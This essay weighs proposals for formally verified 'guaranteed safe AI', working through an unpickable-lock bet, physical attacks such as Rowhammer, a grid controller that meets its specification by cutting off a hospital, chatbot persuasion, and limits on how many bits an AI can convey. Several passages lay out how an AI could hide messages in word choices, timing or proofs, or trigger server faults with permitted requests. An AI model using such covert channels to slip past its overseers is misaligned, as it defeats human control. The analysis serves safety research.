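With the bet's minimum of a thousand keys, ten tries would succeed 1 per cent of the time. Reducing this to one in a million would take ten million keys, which nine pins with six possible heights each would provide (6⁹ ≈ 10.08 million). Something must also enforce the limit of ten tries, because at ten seconds a try the device would get through a thousand keys in less than three hours. A mechanism that jams after ten wrong keys would do this, but it would also let a vandal lock out the owner, and the proof would have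 to cover the mechanism too.

This kind of attack is realistic. *Brute-Force Safecracking* (Schneier, 2011) describes a robot that opened a safe in a few hours by trying combinations one after another. Its builders cut the number of combinations about tenfold, partly because the lock's mechanical tolerances allow slightly wrong combinations to work. If the same reduction applied to the thousand keys, the device would need only about a hundred tries, or 17 minutes. Verifying the design would require showing that the keys differ enough physically that a wrong key would not open the lock.

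Commenters disagreed about whether to settle such questions before betting. One wanted at least a loose discussion of what counts as picking. He thought a surprising custom device should count if it did no damage, but not a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that every specification has unforeseen holes and that finding a good definition is a large part of the project, so a trusted arbiter should judge afterwards. This is probably the sensible way to run a bet, and it means that a person rather than a proof checker will decide whether the specification gap is small enough.

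### Attacks below the modelled level

The bump key works by using momentum, which a model of shapes leaves out. Any level of description can fail in this way, since an attacker may be able to manipulate whatever lies beneath it. Omohundro raised this problem himself, writing that mechanical engineers use formal rules for how steel beams bend, but that an adversary who interferes with the manufacture of the steel can make those rules false.

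His example from computing is Rowhammer, an attack on the memory chips in most computers. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, so an attacker's program can change data that it has no permission to write, without breaking any rule of the digital design. A proof about other software on the same machine normally assumes that memory keeps a value until a program writes a new one, and Rowhammer makes that assumption false.

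Ordinary reliability figures don't help much here. Suppose random faults flip each bit independently, with a probability of one in a billion per day. The chance that two specific bits both flip on the same day is then one in a billion billion, which a designer might reasonably ignore. But an attacker who can choose which memory rows to disturb may be able to flip both on purpose. Omohundro therefore distinguishes random events that an adversary cannot influence, for which ordinary probability is enough, from events that an adversary can influence.

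He calls the existing defences against Rowhammer "fairly hacky" and notes that attackers have found ways round them. He thinks a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could use the model to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access, then translate software into equivalent versions that provably avoid those patterns. If it worked, this would be a real improvement, but it would be a far larger job than verifying the digital circuit, and somebody would still have to show that the model leaves out nothing an attacker can use.

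Omohundro would ideally base proofs on the laws of physics, and for the most critical infrastructure he wants security against any agent that obeys them. But he accepts that even then some steps lack a proof. In comments on Dickson's essay, he gives the example of molecular chaos, the assumption that the velocities of gas particles are uncorrelated before they collide. Physicists have excellent evidence for it but, he believes, no general formal justification. He would add it to the model as an axiom, much as cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. He calls this risky against an adversary who can control matter finely enough to violate the assumption, though he doubts that one will.

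Omohundro is probably right about molecular chaos, and no burglar will open a door by arranging air molecules. Attacks are more likely at the levels between fundamental physics and the engineer's drawing, where lock bumping and Rowhammer both work. Even Dougherty, who supports formal methods, is pessimistic about those levels. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, he lists mechanical engineering alongside human morality as a field in which specifications would not survive a determined search for loopholes.

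### Whether the lock matches the design

Even if the proof is correct and the physical model is good enough, Dickson's fifth limitation still applies, because the owner has to know that the lock on the door matches the one in the proof. A worker may have cut a pin badly, a supplier may have used softer metal, or someone may have added a hidden release.

If inspectors dismantle 300 locks chosen at random from a large batch and find no faults, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the batch are faulty. However, this is little evidence against a corrupt worker having made one bad lock for a particular customer. Inspectors could dismantle that customer's lock, but they would then have to rely on their own work to be sure they had put it back together correctly.

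Advocates propose tamper-evident hardware and cryptographic attestation. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure chips would erase their keys when sensors detect interference. In attestation, a chip holds a secret key installed at the factory. The customer sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a fingerprint of the program it is running. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the verified program, the customer has good evidence that a genuine chip is running that program.

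That conclusion depends on several assumptions that the signature cannot prove. The factory must have put secret keys only into chips that match the design, and nobody must have copied a key. The chip must report its program accurately, and its sensors must detect every practical way of opening it. Someone who alters the chip before the factory installs the key doesn't need to defeat the sensors. A purely mechanical lock has no chip, and adding one could certify the lock's electronics but would not measure its pins.

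Omohundro would extend the checks to a machine's whole history. He envisages trustworthy records of where each component came from, how a factory made it and who maintained it, with robots doing much of the work and a digital model of each physical system. He contrasts this with current paperwork, which he says has let hundreds of Boeing jets fly with defective parts. Signed records would make entries much harder to change later, but would not show that they were true when made, because a person or a sensor had to measure the part, and the sensor would need checking too. Such records could still make fraud much harder, since an attacker would have to corrupt several independent sources instead of one.

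### What a missing lock would show

If no verified lock exists by the end of December, Hatfield-Dodds will win, even if nobody tried to make one. He had said he was happy to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt, but the final terms do not include this. Each outcome would be evidence about something different:

| Outcome | Result of the bet | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
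| Nobody makes a serious attempt | Hatfield-Dodds wins | Advocates and funders did not give the project priority |
| A team tries and cannot finish the proof or the copies | Hatfield-Dodds wins | The task is harder than advocates thought, at least with current tools |
| Someone picks a verified lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins | The physical model, the definition or the manufacture had a gap |
| A verified lock resists experts | Goldhaber wins | The method can work for a small machine, though the lock may still have an undiscovered weakness |

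The lack of an attempt is still weak evidence about feasibility. Dickson argues that practical proofs about physical machines would be so valuable that somebody would already have produced them if they were possible. That argument is less convincing for locks than for drones. As 99% Invisible points out, a burglar can use a crowbar or go through a window, so few homeowners would pay much for a lock that nobody can pick. The $10,000 at stake would not pay for much engineering either. Goldhaber and Omohundro had also recommended preparing for better AI tools rather than building large systems with the tools of 2024.

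But they expected those tools soon, writing in 2024 that within two years AI might produce a verified industrial control system in an afternoon, given a specification. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, but the unpickable lock still doesn't exist. This fits Dickson's view that modelling and specification are the harder part, although the evidence would be stronger if a team had tried to write the model and got stuck.

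Surviving a contest would not prove that a lock cannot be picked, either. According to Amusing Planet's *The Invincible Bramah Lock* (2025), a London lockmaker offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open the lock in his shop window. Hundreds of locksmiths failed, and the lock stayed unpicked for 67 years, until the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs opened it after about 50 hours of work. Under the terms of the bet, a verified lock has to last only until the end of 2027, so even if Goldhaber won, only the proof could rule out someone picking the lock later.

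## The program that must not harm anything else

Deciding what to prove may be the hardest part of proving that a program is safe when it acts on other people's systems. A proof rules out only the damage that somebody has described, and such a program can do damage its author has never considered. The makers of a lock, by contrast, at least agree on the harm they want to prevent.

### Ordinary requests to somebody else's server

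A commenter under Dickson's essay, an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, tried to identify where the difficulty begins. The commenter thinks much of proof-carrying code is within reach. A program could carry a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With better tools, it could carry a proof that it behaves entirely as intended, and a compiler could reject any program without one.

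But suppose the author also wants a proof that the program will never send a series of innocent requests that happens to trigger an unknown fault in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. The commenter saw no way even to state this requirement. The two claims have different forms:

- *Correct behaviour.* For every input x, the program's output on x meets the specification.
- *Harmlessness to others.* For every system s that the program can reach, and every sequence of requests r that it can send, r does no harm in s.

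The main obstacle is that the author has no description of every s, and that "harm" includes faults nobody has found yet. The number of sequences is a lesser obstacle. A program with 20 kinds of request has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten requests, but the proof about whole-number division covered infinitely many inputs. The commenter added that this is the easy case, because one can in principle know a server down to the last bit and reproduce its faults exactly, which nobody can do with a living thing.

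Forbidding the program to affect anything would make it useless. A more promising approach, which computer scientists call assume-guarantee reasoning, divides the proof between the program's developer and the developer of any server it contacts. The program's developer proves that it sends only requests that the server's published rules allow, and the server's developer proves that the server handles every allowed request safely. Neither needs the other's code. This suits Omohundro's plan to rebuild the world's infrastructure in verified form, though he expects older systems to stay vulnerable in the meantime.

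Until the rebuilding is finished, the program's proof protects only the servers whose makers have done their part of the work. An ordinary program would rarely trigger the MySQL fault by chance, but an AI that knew about the fault could trigger it using only allowed requests, and its proof would still pass verification.

Faults of this kind also cause trouble without any attacker. On 9 August 2019, Britain's electricity grid lost a gas power station and an offshore wind farm at almost the same time, and its frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz. Automatic switches cut off about a million customers, and the frequency recovered within minutes. But dozens of trains near London had shut down because their software failed to tolerate a short dip of this size, as it should have, and many could not restart until a technician reached them. The grid's engineers could have foreseen this only if they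 had a correct description of the trains as well as the grid.

In a comment on self-driving cars, Omohundro described a related problem in which an attacker takes control of many vehicles and blocks the roads to extort money. Each car could still keep a safe distance and stop gently, so a proof about a single car would not help. He concluded that a safety analysis needs a formal model and a proof at every level, from the software up to society. That seems right, but somebody has to define harm at each level, and this gets harder at higher levels.

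### Where the value judgements go

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark assigns this job to people, who write the specification that the AI tool must obey. Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem. The objection was mainly about the world model, but it applies at least as well to values. If nobody can say precisely what an AI should never do, a verifier can't check whether the AI will do it.

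Moving a problem can be useful even if the remaining problem is harder. According to Computer Things, a newsletter about software, invalid proofs are common when people check them on paper and much rarer when a theorem prover checks them. Reviewers can then concentrate on side channels and the gap between the specification and the world, which are the weaknesses that remain according to Dougherty's *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*.

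Hatfield-Dodds suggested an exercise that shows how hard it can be to specify safety. In the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, he asked what world model and safety specification could block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is known for his work on gene drives, which make an altered gene spread through a wild population and might one day stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

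The simplest specification is that no altered organism may leave the building. Engineers could prove parts of this, for example that two airlock doors never open together. But this rule would forbid releasing the mosquitoes, which is the purpose of the research. A specification that allowed beneficial releases would have to weigh malaria deaths against possible damage to ecosystems, in countries whose inhabitants may disagree. Requiring a committee's signature would be easy to verify, but the committee would then be making the judgement, as with the approved list of DNA sequences. A rule about organisms also wouldn't cover published papers, which can be among a laboratory's most consequential products.

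This is what Hatfield-Dodds means when he says safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. He recommends Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which describes accidents in which every component worked as intended. His exercise doesn't rule out safe laboratories. They already work under rules that permit some risky research, but those rules use words like "reasonable" that people have to interpret.

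Another participant in the same thread doubted that anyone could formalise social systems, and what people want from them, using current philosophy. Philosophers still disagree about human values and what an agent is, and the commenter thought they were progressing too slowly to settle these questions in time. AI might do the philosophy instead, but that also looked hard, and very few people were working on it.

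The commenter had worked on provable security in cryptography, where it took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than harmlessness. Secrecy is a far narrower idea, and experts still needed several attempts to define it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined a secure scheme as one in which an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents. Their definition did not cover an attacker who sends altered messages to the recipient and watches the response. Researchers extended the definition to cover this attacker around 1990, and in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that such an attack could break the encryption then protecting web traffic.

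Omohundro agreed that important philosophical questions lie ahead but didn't think people had to answer them now. In the short term he wanted formal rules for defending against AI-driven attacks, and in the longer term, infrastructure that lets people make their choices as they go. This is a good answer for procedures, since one can prove that a machine counts votes correctly without knowing how anyone ought to vote. But he also described a future in which people have total freedom "as long as they don't harm other humans or the infrastructure", and hardware can't enforce that condition unless somebody defines harm.

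In a reply under Dickson's essay, Omohundro denied claiming that formal methods could find the rules for any safety property someone might want. He saw great benefit in precisely encoding the safety criteria that people already have. That aim is sensible, and in stating it he concedes that the criteria have to come from something other than formal methods.

### A grid controller that cuts off a hospital

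Ammann names electrical grids as a good use for guaranteed safe AI, and their physics is well understood, but things can still go wrong. In an imaginary town, the generators run at their full output of 100 MW, and a cable brings in another 10 MW. A 10 MW hospital, a 5 MW waterworks, a 5 MW sewage plant and 45 residential districts of 2 MW each use the whole supply.

An AI controls the switches. Its specification requires that the frequency stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz (the legal limits in Great Britain) and that no line carry more than its rated load. The AI also tries to use as few switches as possible, because switching wears out equipment.

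When the cable fails, demand exceeds supply by 10 MW and the generators slow down. In a simple model, the frequency falls at this rate:

*rate of fall = 50 Hz × shortfall / (2 × H × generator capacity)*

H is how long the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If H is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second and leaves the permitted range after one second. The controller therefore has to shed 10 MW almost at once. It can do this by opening only the hospital's switch. The frequency stays in range, no line is overloaded, and the proof is correct.

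The engineers can add a clause to protect the hospital, but this is not the end of the matter:

| Clause added | What the controller does next | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Never cut off the hospital | Cuts off the waterworks and the sewage plant, with two switches | The hospital has light but no water |
| Never cut off water or sewage | Cuts off the same five districts until somebody repairs the cable | Some residents need electric breathing machines |
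| No district may lose power for more than two hours at a stretch | Every two hours, swaps the five districts with five others for one minute | The same people are in the dark almost all day |
| No district may lose power for more than two hours in any 24 | Takes the districts in turn, until it runs out of them | After 18 hours, no permitted action remains |

The last row follows from arithmetic. Five districts must be without power at any time, which comes to 120 district-hours a day, but 45 districts at two hours each allow only 90. If the repair takes longer than 18 hours, no controller can meet the specification. Somebody has to decide which clause to relax, and therefore whose needs matter more.

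Each new clause is an improvement, because the verifier can ensure that the controller never breaks it again. But the proof did not reveal any of the omissions. A person had to notice them by knowing what hospitals do and that patients need water. The controller chose the harmful option without malice, because that option happened to cause the least wear on its switches.

The sequence does not show that the omissions are endless. Real grid operators have dealt with power cuts for decades and keep lists of sites to protect, so a specification based on their experience could be quite good. The omissions run out sooner when a controller can cause fewer kinds of harm, and this one can only open and close switches.

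### Specifying only the states to avoid

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a specification does not have to capture all human preferences. It can define which states of the system are unacceptable in a particular setting and leave performance to a separate requirement. The verifier then has to show that the system reaches a target state without passing through a forbidden one, which is called a *reach-avoid problem*.

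Let T be the target states, such as a repaired cable with every customer connected, and A the states to avoid. Write p(s, k) for the guaranteed chance of reaching T from state s within k steps without entering A. It is 1 if s is in T and 0 if s is in A. It is also 0 for every other state when no steps remain. In all other cases:

*p(s, k) = the lowest average of p(s′, k − 1) over the next state s′, among all the probability distributions the world model allows*

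The verifier starts with k = 0 and works upwards. The policy passes if the result for the starting state is high enough, for instance at least 0.999999. The calculation doesn't require a theory of human flourishing, and a grid engineer can list many states to avoid without one. The engineer can also be cautious by including some harmless states in A.

This is a strong reply to the claim that verification must wait for a complete account of human values. It does less to prevent omissions, because A still has to contain every unacceptable state. Caution works only for quantities that the model includes. Engineers who are unsure how low the frequency can safely go can narrow the permitted range, but no frequency limit will protect people who use breathing machines at home if the model does not record which homes have them.

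A capable optimiser makes this worse. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has long warned that an optimiser will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values if doing so improves the objective even slightly. A human operator who had to shed 10 MW would avoid cutting power to the hospital without being told. The better the controller is at searching, the more likely it is to find a plan that no operator would have considered, such as reconnecting the districts for one minute.

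Engineers could instead allow only states close to normal operation. This suits a grid, which has years of records, but the controller would be of little use in an emergency unlike any on record.

Ammann's design with a backup controller requires only that the system stay recoverable. In the town, a power cut at the hospital would count as recoverable because the backup could restore power within minutes, even if a patient died in those minutes. The word "recoverable" therefore has its own specification gap, which is largest for harms that are quick and permanent.

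Ammann also proposes requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. The aim is to stop the AI from hiding messages in its answers. The requirement also helps against an AI that picks the worst of several permitted options. It does not help when the only answer that meets the specification is harmful, as in the town, where cutting off the hospital was the only way to shed 10 MW with one switch.

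### Audits and the search for counterexamples

An explicit specification has the advantage that people can read it. A hospital manager who sees that the grid's rules never mention hospitals can object before the controller goes into use. Ammann contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it isn't entirely clear how they translate into the model's behaviour. She wants specifications to have version control and shared editing, as software does. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a library of reusable specifications, so that once somebody has thought of the clause about waterworks, every other town could use it.

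Publishing a specification does not ensure that anyone finds its errors in time. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in cryptographic code that the company Cryspen had formally verified. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, and the third was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, it supports both sides of the argument about specifications, because outsiders could find the errors in the open specification, but the errors had survived verification. Reviewers could also compare the ML-KEM specification with an official standard, and no such standard exists for "harm".

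Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification, and for cases that satisfy it but that people would reject. This may be the best of the replies. Today's language models would probably find most of the omissions in the town's specification within minutes, such as hospitals' need for water and some people's dependence on machines at home. They can also suggest things that the formal model leaves out, which a search confined to that model cannot find.

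The search has to be very thorough if the controller is also a capable optimiser. Suppose a draft contains 50 omissions and the assistant finds each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance that it finds all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and at 0.99 it is about 61 per cent. A human operator might never come across the few that remain, but an optimiser that benefits from them may find them quickly. If the assistant is less capable than the controller, the omissions it misses are likely to be those that only the controller can find. Using an equally capable assistant brings back the question of whether to trust it, which is why Ammann wants narrow systems and human audits.

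Repairs can also take a lot of work. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* observes that an AI-written formal model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, because a good model suits the theorem prover's strengths and weaknesses. A clause that takes a minute to add in English may therefore force engineers to rebuild much of the proof.

### Whether other methods have the same gap

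Ammann points out that most approaches to AI safety struggle to turn human intentions into something a machine can follow. People who train a model by rating its answers also forget cases, and the model may learn to please the raters instead of doing what they want. Ammann adds that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least makes them explicit. A commenter on her post who works on guaranteed safe AI went further and said that the conceptual problems in narrowing the specification gap are easier than those in alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals.

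The comparison is fair, and it would be unreasonable to reject verification for a weakness that its rivals share. The weakness takes different forms, however. A model trained on many human judgements may refuse to cut off a hospital even though nobody wrote a rule about hospitals, while a formal specification covers only what its text states. But the trained model may fail unpredictably where the written rule would have held.

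A specification can use a neural network to represent a concept like "harmed", as one level of the 2024 framework allows. The proof then shows that the network would not classify the outcome as harmful. Optimising under this constraint can favour harmful outcomes that the network misclassifies. This moves the omission from the specification's text into the network, where it is harder to see.

Ammann herself says that making the specification explicit is not enough to overcome the gap. She claims instead that it allows more people to notice and correct mistakes, which is a good reason to use explicit specifications but falls short of a guarantee.

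### Harms that nobody has thought of

Some harms are hard to formalise although everybody knows about them. If the town's power cuts always fall on its poorest districts, people will call this unfair, but they may disagree about whether fairness means equal hours without power or equal hardship. Because the engineers know this question has to be decided, they can choose a rough measure, ask the residents, or leave the decision to an official.

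Other harms are easy to formalise once somebody has thought of them. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a refrigerant to replace poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs were neither, but in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A limit on ozone-destroying chemicals is simple to write down, and governments later did so, but the chemists' original requirements didn't include one because nobody had imagined the harm.

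Audits and public debate help more with well-known harms than with harms like ozone loss, because the auditors are likely to share the writers' blind spots. An AI searching for counterexamples might do better, since it can combine knowledge from fields whose experts rarely talk to each other, but nobody can show that it has found every counterexample.

Dietterich's claim that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" is mainly about this second kind of harm. He argues, in words Ammann quotes, that such a proof "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. The roll of a fair die is uncertain only because of chance, but someone who does not know how many sides the die has is also uncertain from lack of knowledge. Bounding the total risk would require an upper limit on the probability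 of events missing from the model, and the model offers no basis for setting one.

Past incidents can sometimes be used to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, estimated this chance as the share of past observations whose type has occurred only once. If a grid operator has recorded 200 harmful incidents and six of them were the only ones of their type, the chance that the next will be of a new type is about 3 per cent. But the method assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones. An optimiser that searches for gaps in the specification breaks this assumption, because its search favours what the list leaves out.

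Dietterich is right about unconditional proof, but his objection doesn't rule out a proof that the controller never cuts off the hospital, provided the model of the switches is correct. Engineers can also make the world less open by limiting what the AI can do. If the hospital's switch has no connection to the controller, the controller cannot open it, whatever the specification omits. Such limits give some protection even against harms that nobody has imagined. But they work by taking away abilities, and a program that must write code or deal with strangers' servers needs many abilities that a grid controller doesn't.

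## The chatbot that must not manipulate its user

A chatbot that controls no other systems can still do harm, because its text changes what people believe and do. A world model for a chatbot therefore has to describe the reader's mind. Dickson thinks this looks even harder than modelling what a DNA sequence does to a body. Advocates have largely given up on proofs about ordinary conversation, but for AI that is good at manipulation, they propose limiting how much it can choose to tell anyone.

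### True sentences that mislead

Dickson gives the example of developers who want to prove that nobody can use a chatbot's answer to misinform people. The user might post the answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Its effect depends on who reads or hears it and in what setting, and Dickson points out that the developers don't even know which minds to model.

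Proving that every sentence is true would not rule out manipulation, because true statements can mislead people when they appear out of context. In October 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The warning matched the studies then available, but the risk had risen only from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers have linked the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. A doctor who knew the original risk could have read the same warning without being misled.

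A specification could require the chatbot to give the actual numbers whenever it says a risk has doubled. This rule would be easy to check and would prevent this particular mistake. But a chatbot can also mislead by leaving out a relevant fact, and which facts are relevant depends on what the reader already believes and is about to do.

### Looking for a cautious model of the mind

Ammann's usual answer to such complexity is that a model can be cautious instead of precise. In the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the reader with a background in program synthesis asked her for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and for a safety specification that would stop an AI from exploiting that psychology.

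A model in which any text could make any reader do anything is sound, because it allows for every real reaction. But it is useless, because no text would ever pass. A useful model has to rule out some reactions, and there must be good grounds for doing so. Engineers modeling a car can measure friction on many roads before they choose a lower bound. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the experimental evidence on persuasion.

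Clark, in *Import AI 414*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading participants towards both right and wrong answers. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, but a large group of researchers in several countries ran the experiment.

A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* later that year. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A checker that caught false claims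 would therefore help, but a model could still select true claims that favour one side.

Neither study provides the bound that a proof needs. An experiment measures the average effect of the tested texts on its participants, but a sound model needs the largest effect that any text could have on any reader, including texts from a more capable AI than anyone has tested. The results don't show that persuasion is unlimited either, since no experiment has found a text that makes every reader obey.

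Persuasion can also be good for people. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A specification that forbade changing people's minds would forbid such conversations. A critic of the 2024 framework asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving that person insane, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

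### Whether Ammann's two statements are consistent

Ammann doesn't claim to have a model of this kind. She says guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on individual people in ways that don't average out under the law of large numbers. Under this law, averages over many independent events are predictable even when single events are not. If each of a million households has a 10 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, the number that do will almost always be between 99,000 and 101,000, although nobody can predict which households they will be.

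This is why a grid controller does not need to model any particular customer. But the calculation assumes that households decide independently, and a chatbot that advises all of them could make that assumption false by telling them to boil their kettles at the same time.

Ammann also intends the approach for AI that may be unsafe to talk to directly because it can model and exploit human psychology. The two statements are consistent because what an AI can do is separate from the job people give it. An AI that is very good at manipulation might be used only to propose settings for an electricity grid, and a proof about those settings doesn't need a model of anyone's mind.

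This works only as long as the AI has no other way to reach people. Engineers who receive a surprising proposal will want to know the reason for it, but if the AI explains it in ordinary language, it is having a conversation with them. They would have to do without an explanation or get one from a system they already trust.

### At most one bit per answer

Even a grid setting or an engineering design could contain a hidden message (steganography). Ammann's uniqueness proofs are meant to limit this, because when there is only one correct answer, the AI can only give it or decline.

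A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If k answers are acceptable and the AI must give one of them, its choice can carry at most log₂ k bits. If it may also decline, the limit is log₂(k + 1) bits, which is 1 bit when k = 1.

| What the AI may do | Number of options | Most information it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Give the only correct answer, or decline | 2 | 1 bit |
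| Give any one of 16 acceptable answers | 16 | 4 bits |
| Write a fixed text with 30 free choices between two synonyms | 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion | 30 bits |
| Answer or decline on 1,000 separate occasions | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

If only one word in ten of a 300-word reply could be swapped for a synonym, the AI would have 30 two-way choices, or about a billion possible versions of the reply. Those 30 bits are enough to encode any nine-digit number for an accomplice who knows the code. Without an accomplice, the AI could still pick the version it expected to influence the reader most.

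The last row shows that small amounts of information add up. A thousand bits can hold about 125 characters in the usual computer encoding, roughly a short text message. Limiting refusals could reduce this amount. If the AI may decline at most ten times in 1,000 uses, it has about 2.7 × 10²³ possible patterns of refusal, or 78 bits. But the AI might then have to be withdrawn after an unlucky run of questions that it really could not answer.

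Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice (its information content in bits). This is a sensible compromise because people can count bits without knowing any psychology.

### What the count leaves out

Another reader thought Ammann's scheme did imply a model of the mind, in which people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits and so must stop using the AI before the total reaches N. The reader then listed several problems with this model.

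An AI that can choose when to answer has another way to send information. If it can reply in any one of 60 distinguishable seconds, the delay carries up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. Its energy use could carry more. The gatekeeper could release every answer at a fixed time, but somebody has to think of each channel and close it. Researchers who study the AI's internal workings could open another channel, because whatever they read there is also a message from the AI.

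The proof could be another channel. Even a unique answer may have many valid proofs, so a person who reads the proof receives information not included in the count. The gatekeeper should therefore check the proof and then discard it. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that nobody needs to understand the proof, and if so, discarding it loses little.

Nobody knows a safe value for N either. The reader thought N should depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand over a year. The reader also suggested using the first few bits to ask the AI for a higher safe limit. But people could rely on its reply only if it came with a proof about human psychology, and that proof would need the model that the scheme was supposed to replace.

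The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm. One bit can tell an accomplice whether to attack today, and a long novel usually does its readers no harm. Still, the limit seems to remove most of what makes a manipulative AI dangerous in conversation. An AI that can only give the single correct answer or stay silent cannot flatter its user or build up a false argument over several weeks.

### Tasks with one right answer

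Some tasks have exactly one right answer. Every whole number above 1 has only one list of prime factors in ascending order, and a properly made sudoku has only one solution. The question of whether a bridge design meets a written rule also has one correct answer, provided the rule is precise.

Most things people ask chatbots for, such as a letter of condolence, a translation, a computer program or medical advice, have many acceptable versions. The same is true of many tasks outside conversation. A delivery round has only one lowest possible cost, for example, but several routes may achieve it.

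A tie-break can sometimes make the answer unique, such as choosing the alphabetically first of the cheapest routes. The AI then has to prove that every other route costs more, or costs the same and comes later, which can be far harder than proving that a route works. The obvious tie-break for programs is to choose the shortest, but Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any given formal system can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest with their output.

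A simpler method is to standardize the answer before anyone sees it. A trusted program could rename the variables in code according to a fixed scheme, or replace each word with the first of its synonyms. This would remove the 30 bits in the earlier example, but the AI would still choose which facts to mention, and that choice matters most for advice.

Ammann's own preferred uses include supply chains and R&D, where there are usually many good plans. There, people would mostly have to rely on the weaker limit on entropy, and a detailed plan could easily contain hundreds of free choices.

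### Influence only through agreed goals

The same issue came up in 2024, when a critic questioned the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues had just published. One co-author replied that very capable AI should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people had agreed on beforehand. It would be acceptable, for example, if the AI designed a better solar panel and people thought differently about energy because the panel worked. He thought that safe general-purpose chatbots this capable would first require a solution to value alignment. But he expected that the economy could grow enormously without them, using systems such as robots that install solar panels and speak to people only from a highly structured script.

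The author also warned that messages could be hidden in irrelevant details of a design. He proposed training the AI with penalties for needless complexity and for favouring some designs over others that are equally complex. He expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and hoped to fund an experiment by the end of 2025. The experiment would resemble the "sleeper agents" research, in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a hidden trigger and then tested whether safety training removed the behaviour.

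The critic replied that this still let a malicious superintelligence manipulate people indirectly, which was too weak an assurance for something called "guaranteed safe". An AI can manipulate people by leaving things out, which need not make a design more complex. The critic added that such penalties would probably suppress helpful behaviour as well, because an AI that can act in ways nobody considered can do harm as well as help.

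The critic's objection to the word "guaranteed" seems right. A uniqueness proof sets a maximum on how much the AI can choose to convey, whereas a training penalty only makes hidden messages less likely, by an amount that must be estimated from experiments. The penalty could still be worth having. The author acknowledged a different drawback, which was that the most likely failure of the approach was an AI that did nothing at all.

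Dalrymple himself has since become more interested in AI that people could trust to have good values. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with him after he left as director of the UK programme, describes his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. He now sees this as part of a path to coalitions of aligned AI systems, and has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent.

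## The large neural network whose behaviour is to be proved

Even with a perfect world model and an undisputed specification, engineers would have to reason about every output a trained network can produce to prove that it meets the specification. They would have to do this using weights that nobody wrote by hand. Critics call this intractable, a word they use for two objections that have different answers. Sometimes they mean that the proof would take too long to find, and sometimes that no general method of finding it can exist.

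### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network is a long calculation. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Verification researchers mostly study the ReLU, a function that keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero.

Interval propagation runs the network on a whole range of inputs at once, rather than one input at a time as in testing, by computing lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 3, then a + b lies between 2 and 4. The final range is a sound overapproximation because it contains every output that can occur, and computing it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

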